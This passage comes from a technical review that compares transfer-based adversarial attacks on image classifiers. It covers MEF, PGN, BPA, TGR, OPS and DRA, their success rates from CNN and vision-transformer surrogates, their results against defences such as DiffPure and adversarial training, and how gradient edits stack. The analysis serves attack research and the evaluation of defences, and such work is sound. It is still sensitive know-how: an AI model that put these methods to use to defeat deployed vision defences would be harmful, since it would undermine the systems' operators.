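| MI-FGSM | 1 | 14.5% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| SGM | 1 | 18.9% | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| LinBP | 1 | 18.9% | 72.1% | 30.7% |
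| BPA | 1 | 41.4% | 92.1% | 58.0% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 25.2% | 76.9% | 44.4% |
| MEF | 20 | 68.4% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 31.9% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| GRA | 21 | 46.3% | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| PGN | 40 | 50.1% | 86.8% | 67.3% |

BPA is by far the best of the three edits to the backward pass. It adds 35 points to MI-FGSM's success rate on transformers, compared with 11 for SGM and 8 for LinBP. LinBP does better than SGM on the CNNs, mainly because of its results on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2. It fools VGG-16 on 87.7% of images but Inception-v3 on only 47.5%.

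Averaging gradients over nearby images seems to help more when the attack has to transfer to a different architecture. BPA beats PGN by five points on CNNs but trails it by nine on transformers. The gap in success rate between CNNs and transformers is 34 points for BPA, 20 for PGN and 12 for MEF. MEF's smaller gap is partly a ceiling effect, since it fools the CNNs on almost 94% of images. But that can't be the full explanation, because BPA's success rate on CNNs is nearly as high and its gap is far larger.

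The benchmark also includes gradient norm penalty (GNP). Like PGN, this attack penalises the length of the gradient and estimates the penalty from a finite difference, but only at the current image. GNP fools the four transformers on 30.1% of images, seven points more than MI-FGSM. PGN, which repeats the calculation at 20 random neighbours, scores 37 points higher than GNP. This supports the earlier evidence that the sampling matters more than the flatness penalty.

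The same seems to be true of MEF. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, introduced its first version as NCS. The attacker tries to raise the average loss of 20 neighbours while keeping the standard deviation of their losses low. The full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}(J) - \lambda\,\sigma(J),$$

where $J$ is the loss at a neighbour. Differentiating it gives each neighbour's gradient a weight proportional to

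$$1 - \lambda\,\frac{J_i - \mathbb{E}(J)}{\sigma(J)}.$$

Qiu and colleagues set λ to the step size divided by the number of steps, which is about 0.0006 for pixel values between 0 and 1. A neighbour whose loss is one standard deviation above the average therefore gets 0.06% less weight. The penalty on uneven losses has almost no direct effect, and the attack gives the 20 gradients nearly equal weight in its average.

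The positions of the neighbours are more distinctive. NCS draws them within twice the perturbation budget and then moves each pixel value by another 2.4 levels, which is meant to find a point where the objective is lower. To save computation, it chooses the direction from gradients it has already computed:

$$x'_{t,i} = x_{t,i} - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\tilde g_{t-2,i} - \tilde g_{t-1,i}\right).$$

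The shift is downhill if a pixel's gradient fell from 0.5 two steps ago to 0.3 at the last step, and uphill if it rose from 0.3 to 0.5. The rule therefore doesn't consistently move toward a worse point, yet Qiu and colleagues found that it transferred better than always moving against the last gradient. This result doesn't fit very well with their explanation that the attack succeeds by accounting for the worst nearby case.

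### What remains at equal computation

Qiu and colleagues claim that MEF beats the best earlier attack with half the computation. The benchmark supports this, since MEF leads PGN by 14 points on transformers and uses 20 gradients per step to PGN's 40. Extra computation can't explain that lead, but it could explain much of MEF's 59-point lead over MI-FGSM.

A fair baseline for MEF would average the gradients of 20 plain random neighbours. The benchmark doesn't report one, but earlier tests allow an estimate. PGN beat random neighbours by ten points on average in tests by Niu and colleagues, and by five points on a ViT in tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. If PGN's lead were similar in this benchmark, random neighbours would fool the four transformers on about 57% to 63% of images. Random sampling would then account for 34 to 40 points of MEF's lead over MI-FGSM, and the way MEF places its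 samples would account for the other 19 to 24. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different surrogates and targets.

An older set of results shows how much these comparisons depend on the surrogate. *TransferAttack*, a code library by Wang, Yin and colleagues, lists success rates for attacks crafted on a ResNet-18, including attacks published up to 2024. It uses 1,000 images that all or most of the tested models classify correctly. The next table compares success rates on the same four types of transformer. For MEF, the ResNet-18 figure comes from NCS, the first version of the method.

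| Attack | Gradients per step | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 22.8% | 29.3% |
| SGM | 1 | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Random resizing | 1 | 40.5% | 44.8% |
| BPA | 1 | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| SMI-FGRM | 13 | 41.9% | 27.4% |
| MIG | 20 | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| MEF | 20 | 81.6% | 60.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 46.7% | 44.9% |
| GRA | 21 | 63.0% | 47.1% |
| PGN | 40 | 67.3% | 49.5% |

MEF is well ahead on both surrogates, and PGN, GRA, VMI-FGSM and MI-FGSM rank in the same order on both. But the gains over MI-FGSM differ greatly between surrogates. PGN's gain is 45 points with ResNet-50 but only 20 with ResNet-18, and BPA's falls from 35 points to 13. SMI-FGRM, which combines rescaled gradients with sampling, goes from 19 points above MI-FGSM to two points below it.

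With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, random resizing matches VMI-FGSM while computing one gradient per step instead of 21. It also beats BPA by three points, but with ResNet-50, BPA beats it by more than 17. The best choice for an attacker with a limited budget therefore depends on the surrogate. ResNet-50 is deeper, so an edit like BPA can act at more layers, but the two networks may also have been trained differently. These results don't show which difference explains the reversal.

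Wang and colleagues note that several later attacks fail to beat VMI-FGSM, which they take as a sign of unfair comparisons in the literature. One of their examples is AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign step with adaptive step sizes from the Adam optimiser. But this comparison is also unfair, because AI-FGTM uses one gradient per step and VMI-FGSM uses 21. MI-FGSM is a better baseline, and AI-FGTM falls short of it too, at 21.4% against 22.8% on transformers.

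### From ViT to other models

The attacks in the next table all use ViT as the surrogate and compute about one gradient per step, so differences in computation matter much less.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Four CNNs | Three other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNA and PatchOut | 47.3% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| VDC | 51.6% | 63.9% | 68.7% |
| FPR | 56.6% | 73.1% | 64.2% |
| TGR | 57.9% | 68.9% | 68.5% |
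| ATT | 61.1% | 70.1% | 75.0% |

ATT transfers best to other transformers, and FPR transfers best to CNNs, except ResNet-50. FPR beats TGR on CNNs by 4.2 points here, compared with 7.6 in the tests by Ren and colleagues. On other transformers, FPR trails TGR by more than four points. FPR changes the forward pass, while TGR and ATT rescale the gradient, so neither approach is better for both kinds of target.

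VDC and TGR perform equally well on transformers, although VDC adds routes for gradients from deep layers and TGR weakens those gradients. On CNNs, TGR is five points ahead.

PNA and PatchOut do worst in every column, but the benchmark may understate them. Wang and colleagues describe the combined attack without the term that rewards longer perturbations, which added a good deal to its success in the original ablation. If their code also omits it, they tested a weaker version. ATT has its own scheme for dropping patches, while TGR and VDC have none, so ATT's lead doesn't come only from its gradient edit.

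In *TransferAttack*, TGR's lead over PNA and PatchOut is larger, at 19 points on both CNNs and other transformers. PNA and PatchOut fool the ViT surrogate itself on only 81.3% of images there, compared with 95.3% in the 2026 benchmark. Neither set of results seems to come from a settled implementation of the attack.

More seriously, neither the benchmark nor the older results in *TransferAttack* include plain MI-FGSM from ViT, so neither source shows how much any of these edits adds. Subtracting the gains that Ren and colleagues measured for PNA with PatchOut, TGR and FPR gives an estimated baseline of 40% to 43% on the CNNs, while subtracting the gain from TGR's original paper gives 55%. PNA with PatchOut adds at least 15 points over the lower baseline but only three over the higher one.

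### Changing the input or the surrogate instead

OPS has the highest overall average success rate in the benchmark. It fools ViT on 90.6% of images crafted on ResNet-50, compared with 68.4% for MEF, and averages 94.8% over the four transformers. OPS treats each pairing of an image transformation with the surrogate as a new model, adds random perturbations to the image, and accumulates gradients over the resulting variants. It therefore combines transformations with the nearby sampling that accounts for much of MEF's success.

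The benchmark gives no gradient count for OPS, so the amount of computation behind its 13-point lead over MEF on transformers is unknown. OPS is also exceptional among the transformation attacks. The next best on ViT, L2T, learns which transformations to apply at each step and reaches 63.2% on ViT and 79.6% on the four transformers, slightly less than MEF.

DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack to pull its gradient towards the direction in which images of the correct class become more common. It fools ViT on 75.3% of images and the four transformers on an average of 82.0%, about the same as MEF. After this training, DRA needs no extra gradients per image, but the attacker must have suitable training data and enough computation to fine-tune the network.

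IAA also aims to align gradients with the data distribution, but it reaches only 33.1% on the transformers. DRA retrains the surrogate's weights, which gives the attacker much more freedom than adjusting IAA's two settings. Fine-tuning can also change many other properties of the surrogate, so these results don't prove that the alignment causes DRA's success.

Training a surrogate for transfer doesn't guarantee good results. MTA trains its surrogate so that attacks on it also fool existing models, but its average on the transformers is 28.9%, lower than IAA's.

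For a ViT surrogate, LL2S is the most successful method, fooling the CNNs on 84.3% of images and the other transformers on 85.8%. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases the attack on the observation that a ViT can skip some of its computation without losing much accuracy. The attack randomly drops attention links, swaps attention maps between heads, adds tokens from the clean image, and averages several versions of each MLP with different neurons switched off. It learns during the attack which of these changes to make in each block, and also learns extra tokens intended to make the surrogate more robust.

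Liu and colleagues tested the changes separately. As they masked more attention links, success on other models rose and then fell. Success on the surrogate stayed high until they masked about 40% of the links, then fell. Switching off 30% of the MLP neurons worked best, and using more versions of the MLP consistently helped. A moderate amount of disruption therefore seems useful, as it does with AMD, the random attention weighting in FPR.

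The formula for dropping links multiplies their attention scores by zero before the softmax, so the dropped links still receive some attention. Suppose a token has two links with scores of 3 and −2, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.993 and 0.007. Masking the first link changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12, so the masked link still gets most of the attention. Masking the second link instead raises its weight from 0.007 to 0.047. If the code matches the formula, the operation makes attention more even rather than sparse.

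Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks across categories, because an attacker can combine them. Gradient edits are still useful, but OPS and DRA show that improving them isn't the only way to fool a transformer with adversarial examples made on a CNN, and it may not be the best.

### Defended models

The benchmark includes an adversarially trained model and four other defences. HGD passes the image through a network that removes noise before classification. Randomized smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer. NRP uses a trained network to clean the image. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of model that generates images from noise.

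The next table gives success rates for attacks from ResNet-50.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| Patch-wise attack | 42.1% | 35.3% | 35.0% | 60.1% | 38.3% |
| BPA | 43.9% | 76.3% | 33.2% | 76.9% | 29.4% |
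| GRA | 49.7% | 73.6% | 43.1% | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| PGN | 49.0% | 75.2% | 42.3% | 78.0% | 44.5% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

I-FGSM has a success rate of 39.7% on the adversarially trained model and 7.5% on ViT, but most of the 39.7% is probably not an effect of the attack. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images, and the benchmark counts the resulting errors as successes. Wang and colleagues don't report the model's error rate on unperturbed images, but weak attacks all score between about 38% and 41% on it, and the lowest result for any untargeted attack is 38.4%. This suggests that the model misclassifies around 39% of unperturbed images.

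If the model still gets those images wrong after the attack, the share of originally correct images that the attack newly fools is

$$q = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - c}{1 - c},$$

where $c$ is the clean error. With $c$ at 39%, I-FGSM newly fools about 1% of the images that the model had classified correctly. GRA, the best of the gradient-based attacks here, fools about 18%, and MEF fools 14%. OPS reaches 36% and DRA 52%. The exact figures depend on the assumed clean error, but no plausible value turns the gradient-based attacks into strong attacks on this model.

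The ResNet-18 results in *TransferAttack* have a similar floor on the adversarially trained model, where the weakest attacks score 29% to 30%. I-FGSM scores 30.3%, and NCS, the best gradient-based attack, scores 41.3%. The floor is about ten points lower than in the 2026 benchmark, but the range above it is much the same. This would make sense if the image selection reduced the clean errors without removing them.

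Targeted attacks offer a cleaner test because a model rarely misclassifies an unmodified image as the class that the attacker chose. Apart from OPS, no targeted attack in the benchmark succeeded on more than 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained model, even with 300 steps. These tests don't include the single-surrogate gradient edits in the table.

OPS is again an exception. Its targeted success is 45.2% on the adversarially trained model and 70.0% on HGD, but only 13.0% on ViT and 19.7% on VGG-16, so its targeted perturbations apparently work better on defended models than on ordinary ones. One possible reason is that OPS produces coarse patterns that resemble the chosen class, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

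Randomized smoothing also has a floor, probably about 26%. By the same formula, BPA newly fools 10% of images and PGN 22%, compared with 59% for OPS and 81% for DRA. DRA's fine-tuning may give the surrogate gradients more like those of robust models, which could explain its large lead over all the other attacks on these two defences.

MEF beats PGN by 11.5 points on HGD and 3.6 on NRP, but trails it slightly on the other three defences: adversarial training, smoothing and DiffPure. HGD is about as vulnerable to these attacks as an ordinary CNN. BPA and PGN both fool it on about three quarters of images, so its denoiser gives little protection against a perturbation that already transfers well.

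Success against DiffPure depends on a different property of the perturbation. TI-FGSM's blur raises the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%, and the patch-wise attack reaches 38.3%. Both use one gradient per step, yet they beat VMI-FGSM, which uses 21 and reaches 22.9%. On the four transformers, both attacks do worse than MI-FGSM, at 18.5% and 19.8%. A coarse perturbation is probably harder for DiffPure to remove because it looks less like noise. The blur also adds five points against smoothing, which fits this explanation, but it slightly lowers success against NRP.

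NRP is unusual because I-FGSM fools it on 42.3% of images, a higher rate than for any undefended model except the surrogate. In the older results from ResNet-18, I-FGSM fools NRP on only 13.7%. NRP cleans the image and then passes it to an ordinary classifier, but Wang and colleagues don't state which one they used. If it resembles ResNet-50, even weak attacks from ResNet-50 would transfer to it unusually well. The NRP column therefore measures the match between surrogate and classifier as well as the strength of the purification.

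Averaging over the five defences hides these differences. TI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM by six points on average, but most of that improvement comes from a 19-point gain on DiffPure. An attacker who expects adversarial training needs a different attack from one who expects purification.

### Weights, step size and saved images

The choice of pretrained weights affects both the surrogate and target models in a test. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer ResNet weights in the torchvision library because they were trained with stronger augmentation and resist attacks better. If the benchmark uses these weights, they may explain why ResNet-50 is the hardest CNN to fool for all five ViT attacks above. TGR, for example, fools ResNet-50 on 57.9% of images, compared with 80.3% for VGG-16.

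The newer weights may also make ResNet-50 a worse surrogate for simple attacks, as heavy augmentation appeared to do in tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. MI-FGSM does transfer less well to transformers from ResNet-50 than from ResNet-18, although the two networks also differ in depth and were tested on different images. Papers that report results for "ResNet-50" may therefore have attacked quite different models.

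Attacks with the same limit and number of steps can still make perturbations of different average size. For example, the patch-wise attack takes longer steps, and momentum keeps pixels moving in a steadier direction. The benchmark doesn't report average perturbation size, so some of the differences between attacks could come from making larger perturbations within the limit.

Rounding can also make comparisons unfair. Some studies test perturbed images that have fractional pixel values, which an attacker couldn't save in an ordinary image file. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPEG before testing it.

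Rounding alone should have little effect at the standard settings. A pixel that moves at all ten steps without hitting the ends of the pixel range finishes 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 levels from its original value, and rounding to a whole level changes this by at most 0.4. JPEG compression could have a much larger effect because it also discards fine detail, so PNG and JPEG tests aren't interchangeable.

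With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three points. Comparisons between attacks on the same images are usually more precise, but the 0.2-point gap between VDC and TGR on transformers is still no evidence of a difference. The gaps between MI-FGSM, BPA and MEF are far too large to be due to chance.

Xiaosen Wang and Zhijin Ge, two of the benchmark's authors, both worked on PGN, one of the attacks it tests. Wang also helped to design two others, VMI-FGSM and BPA. Familiarity with a method makes it easier to choose good settings for it, but all three attacks finish behind MEF, DRA and OPS, which come from other groups.

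### Earlier benchmarks

Li and colleagues created TA-Bench in 2023 because existing libraries, such as CleverHans and Foolbox, also had to serve white-box tests and covered few transfer attacks. TA-Bench includes more than 30 methods. Its targets classify all the clean images correctly, so it avoids the problem that makes the 2026 results on defended models hard to interpret. Its budget and number of steps differ from those of the newer benchmark, so the two benchmarks' success rates aren't comparable.

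Li and colleagues warned that fair tests might overturn some earlier conclusions. Even a fair comparison on one surrogate may not hold on another, since the rankings changed between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. TA-Bench also predates MEF, ATT and FPR, so it can't show whether their gains would hold under its stricter choice of images.

TAA-Bench, released by Jin and colleagues in February 2024, provides a common framework for running ten attack methods on different models. It covers far fewer methods than TA-Bench and predates the strongest attacks in the 2026 results.

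Li and colleagues also mention a benchmark from the same period that examines how noticeable the perturbations are. The 2026 tables don't include such a measure. Two perturbations can stay within 16/255 and still look different, because one may change most pixels by the full amount in smooth patches while the other makes smaller, scattered changes. The success of attacks such as OPS or the patch-wise attack on defended models might therefore come with a more visible pattern, which success rates don't measure.

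## Stacking gradient edits

The benchmark tests most edits one at a time on top of MI-FGSM, but an attacker can combine several in one attack. The order matters for some combinations and not for others. One step usually runs as follows:

1. During each backward pass, edits such as SGM, BPA, PNA and TGR change the gradient inside the surrogate.
2. The attacker edits the resulting input gradient, for example by blurring it.
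3. The attacker averages the gradients from nearby images, transformed copies or several surrogates.
4. Normalisation divides the average by the sum of its absolute values.
5. The result goes into the momentum sum.
6. The attacker takes a sign step, with or without staircase weights, and clips the image.

Blurring and averaging are both linear, so swapping steps 2 and 3 gives the same result. Averaging first takes less computation, because an attacker with 20 neighbours blurs one averaged gradient instead of 20 separate ones.

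The order matters when gradients are both normalised and averaged, as it did in the ensemble of a CNN and a ViT. Suppose the gradients for two pixels are (6, −2) at one image and (−1, 1) at a neighbouring image. Averaging them first gives (2.5, −0.5), but dividing each by its L1 norm first gives an average of (0.125, 0.125), so the second pixel moves in the opposite direction. If signs are taken before averaging, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) cancel and neither pixel moves.

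GGS, for example, sums its 20 gradients before normalising, so a neighbour with a large gradient can outweigh the others within a step.

### TESSER's order

TESSER weakens or cuts the gradients in each block before it weights the tokens. Guesmi and Shafique argue that this order suppresses noisy gradients before the token weights amplify the meaningful ones.

These edits all multiply the gradient by factors that don't depend on it, so their order within a module can't affect the result. On ViT-B/16, the weakening factor for the attention map is 0.45 and the token weights run from 0.5 to 0.9. A token with a weight of 0.9 keeps 0.45 × 0.9 = 40.5% of its gradient in either order. At the published settings for all four surrogates, TESSER also never amplifies a token's gradient, because the product of the two factors is at most 1.

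Order matters when an edit ranks gradients by size. Suppose an attacker combines TESSER's weights with a rule that removes the largest token gradient, and two tokens have gradients of 10 and 8 and weights of 0.5 and 0.9. If the rule is applied first, it removes the first token's gradient, and weighting reduces the second's to 7.2. If the weights are applied first, the gradients become 5 and 7.2, so the rule removes the second token's gradient and leaves the first's at 5. TGR and ATT both single out extreme gradients, so order could matter in the same way if either were combined with TESSER's token weights.

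### One edit on eight base attacks

Season splits the gradient into coarse and fine parts. It replaces the momentum and sign steps of a base attack and keeps everything before them, so it can be combined with almost any attack that produces an input gradient. Wang, Gao and Xu tested it on eight base attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate model, using 5,000 images, ten steps of 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 16/255. They averaged the results over five CNNs, two transformers and an MLP-Mixer.

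| Base attack | Alone | With Season | Gain | Gain on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-FGSM (darkened copies) | 58.6% | 74.6% | 16.0 | 9.9 |
| TI-FGSM (blurred gradient) | 53.5% | 69.0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| VMI-FGSM (random neighbours) | 74.5% | 82.8% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 63.7% | 67.8% | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Admix (mixed images) | 73.2% | 76.9% | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| PI-FGSM | 65.5% | 68.7% | 3.3 | 5.1 |
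| NI-FGSM (look-ahead) | 67.7% | 69.1% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| DI-FGSM (random resizing) | 82.9% | 83.8% | 1.0 | 2.2 |

(Wang, Gao and Xu cite the patch-wise attack for PI-FGSM but describe the look-ahead attack of the same name, so it is unclear which one they ran.)

The mean gain is 6.6 points, but it falls to 3.6 without SI-FGSM and TI-FGSM. Both start below plain MI-FGSM, so part of their improvement only closes that gap. TI-FGSM with Season beats MI-FGSM by only 5.3 points. SI-FGSM's low starting point is odd, because averaging over darkened copies greatly improved transfer in tests by Lin and colleagues. Perhaps this baseline ran without momentum and Season supplied it.

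The choice of base attack mattered more than adding Season. Random resizing alone, which needs only one gradient per step, reached 82.9%, as high as any of the other seven attacks with Season added. Wang, Gao and Xu conclude that Season works best with variance tuning, but in their results random resizing with Season scored one point higher.

Random resizing and the look-ahead in NI-FGSM seem to correct much of what Season corrects, which would explain why Season adds little to either. Random resizing already fools the CNNs on 94% to 98% of images, but a lack of room to improve can't fully explain its small gain, because it fails on almost half of the images against ViT-B/16 and Season adds only 2.2 points there. The strength of the base attack can't alone explain the differences in gain, since VMI-FGSM is stronger than NI-FGSM and gains six times as much.

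Wang, Gao and Xu also tried five CNN surrogates at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, but only with MI-FGSM and random resizing. Adding Season changed average success by between −0.6 and +3.6 points. With MI-FGSM, the change was always positive and averaged about 1.8 points. With random resizing, it averaged 0.5 points and was negative for two of the surrogates at 16/255. These tests used 1,024 images, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little.

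With ResNet-50 at 16/255, Season added 2.2 points to MI-FGSM in this check, about half the 4.1 points in the main test. The step size, which was 1.6/255 in the check, is a likelier cause than the images, which also differed. In an ablation with the same number of images, the gain was still 3.8 points on three of the targets.

Someone who already uses random resizing should therefore expect Season to add about one point, not the reported 6.6. More generally, the average gain over many base attacks is a poor guide to how much an edit adds to the best one.

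### Transforming the input twice

Random resizing also changes how ensemble attacks compare. Zou and colleagues tested several attacks with and without random resizing, including their own NAMEA, which also uses image regions that a surrogate ignores. The table shows average success over nine ViTs and eight CNNs for the mixed ensemble at 8/255.

| Ensemble attack | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with random resizing |
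|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.6% | 56.4% |
| SVRE | 43.8% | 62.7% |
| AdaEA | 47.4% | 59.1% |
| CWA | 42.2% | 65.6% |
| SMER | 51.2% | 75.1% |
| NAMEA | 60.8% | 80.4% |

AdaEA beats CWA by five points without resizing but trails it by more than six with resizing. NAMEA's lead over SMER shrinks as the base attack improves, from 13.3 points with I-FGSM to 9.6 with momentum and 5.3 with both momentum and resizing. Zou and colleagues attribute SMER's large gain from resizing to its learned surrogate weights, but CWA gains almost as much without learning weights.

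Zou and colleagues then added block shuffling and rotation (BSR), which cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. When the base attack already resized the image at random, SMER's success with BSR dropped sharply and NAMEA's dropped slightly. They suggest that two transformations together may change the image so much that it loses most of its meaningful content. They think NAMEA is less affected because the gradients from ignored regions keep its direction steadier.

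The suggestion is plausible. When Liu and colleagues disrupted a ViT's attention, success similarly rose at first and then fell. But the amount of change can't be the only factor, because NAMEA, which covers part of one version with noise, alters its input more than SMER does. A simple check would be to measure how often the surrogates still recognise clean images after both transformations.

Zou and colleagues also ran SMER with as many altered copies of the image per inner update as NAMEA uses. NAMEA still performed better, so its advantage doesn't come only from processing more copies.

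### Adding SGM to other attacks

SGM, which weakens the gradient through residual branches, has been tested in the widest range of combinations. Wang, Mo and colleagues added it to 35 attacks with γ = 0.6. The next table shows how many points SGM added to some of them. SIA applies a different random transformation to each block of the image, and RFA changes the surrogate's weights.

| Base attack | ResNet-50 to six CNNs | ResNet-50 to three transformers | ViT-B to six CNNs | ViT-B to three transformers |
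|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.8 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| SMI-FGRM | 10.7 | 11.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| SIA | 8.9 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| RFA | 6.8 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| VDC | – | – | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| TGR | – | – | 2.3 | 0.8 |

(These averages leave out ResNet-152 as a target. The reported rate for PGD with SGM there is 99.98%, higher than for any of the stronger attacks with SGM, which looks like an error.)

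When the attacks are generated on ResNet-50, adding SGM improves RFA more than PGD on transformers, even though RFA is already much stronger. RFA alone fools the three transformers on 53.4% of images, compared with 8.3% for PGD. On CNNs, SGM improves RFA less than PGD, mostly because RFA fails on fewer images to begin with. SGM removes 33% of RFA's failures there and 22% of PGD's.

With ViT-B as the surrogate, SGM adds ten points to SIA on transformers but less than one to TGR, even though TGR had more room to improve. Without SGM, TGR averages 26.3% and SIA averages 51.5%. SGM probably helps TGR less because TGR already scales down the gradient through the same branches, while SIA changes the image. TGR keeps 25% of the gradient at each MLP and SGM would reduce that to 15%, so the combination is close to TGR with a different scaling factor.

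SGM can also lower attack success when it is the only edit. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* reports that adding SGM to MI-FGSM with Visformer-S as the surrogate lowered average success from 40.8% to 37.4% on ordinary CNNs and from 20.5% to 12.4% on adversarially trained CNNs. With PiT-B as the surrogate, adding SGM raised average success on ordinary CNNs from 32.0% to 44.1%.

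### Do the gains add up?

TGR's ablation on ViT-B/16 shows that edits within one attack can overlap. On ViTs, the attention map edit gained 11.2 points and the QKV edit 7.9, but together they gained only 13.5. The gradient through the attention map continues into the queries and keys, so the two edits partly act on the same path. The MLP edit acts on a separate path, and combining it with either of the others gained slightly more than the sum of their individual gains.

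The gains from Zhu and colleagues' two components, GNS and HFA, also overlap. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM's results in the TGR paper average about 42% over what appear to be the same 15 models. Relative to that baseline, each component alone adds roughly 20 points, but the two together add only about 31.

Several papers add PatchOut, which updates a random subset of patches at each step, to edits of the backward pass, so their results offer another test of stacking. The next table averages results over the same four ViT surrogates: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S/24 and Visformer-S. The last two rows come from Guesmi and Shafique, and the others come from the TGR paper.

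| Attack | Ordinary CNNs | With PatchOut | Adversarially trained CNNs | With PatchOut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 36.4% | 38.4% | 21.1% | 23.0% |
| SGM | 38.9% | 42.1% | 19.5% | 21.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 47.5% | 50.9% | 31.5% | 34.4% |
| PNA | 49.4% | 54.7% | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| TGR | 56.7% | 60.1% | 33.8% | 37.2% |
| ATT | 67.6% | 69.5% | 43.8% | 46.1% |
| TESSER | 74.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 57.0% |

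PatchOut adds more to PNA and TGR than to MI-FGSM, so it seems to fix a different problem from these edits. The gains are small and vary by surrogate. Against ordinary CNNs, PatchOut added almost ten points to PNA with Visformer-S as the surrogate, but only about one point to TGR with PiT-B.

Guesmi and Shafique describe TESSER as orthogonal to input diversity because its performance improves further with PatchOut. Against ordinary CNNs, however, PatchOut improved TESSER with only two of the four surrogates. Success rose by about five points with ViT-B/16 and four with PiT-B, but fell by one with CaiT-S/24 and two with Visformer-S. These drops suggest that the benefits of TESSER and PatchOut aren't fully independent.

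### Which combinations work in both directions

Few combinations have transfer results both from a CNN to transformers and from a transformer to CNNs. The next table lists the main ones in these papers.

| Combination | CNN to transformers | Transformer to CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| SGM with SMI-FGRM, SIA or RFA | Success rose | Success rose |
| SGM with TGR or VDC | Not tested | Success rose slightly |
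| PatchOut with PNA, TGR, ATT or TESSER | Not tested | Mostly rose |
| Season with eight base attacks | Success rose | Not tested |
| BPA with SGM | Not tested | Not tested |

Some of the gaps follow from the methods' designs. PNA and VDC need attention layers, and BPA needs layers that a standard ViT lacks. BPA could still attack transformers using a CNN surrogate, but Wang, Tong and He tested its combination with SGM only against other CNNs. NAMEA's tests with BSR don't fit either column because the ensemble contains both kinds of surrogate.

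Season needs only the input gradient, so it could run on a ViT without modification. Its CNN results may not carry over, though, because Wang, Gao and Xu designed it to correct excess fine detail in CNN gradients. Season also hasn't been tried on top of SGM or any other edit to the backward pass; all eight of its base attacks leave the surrogate's derivatives unchanged.
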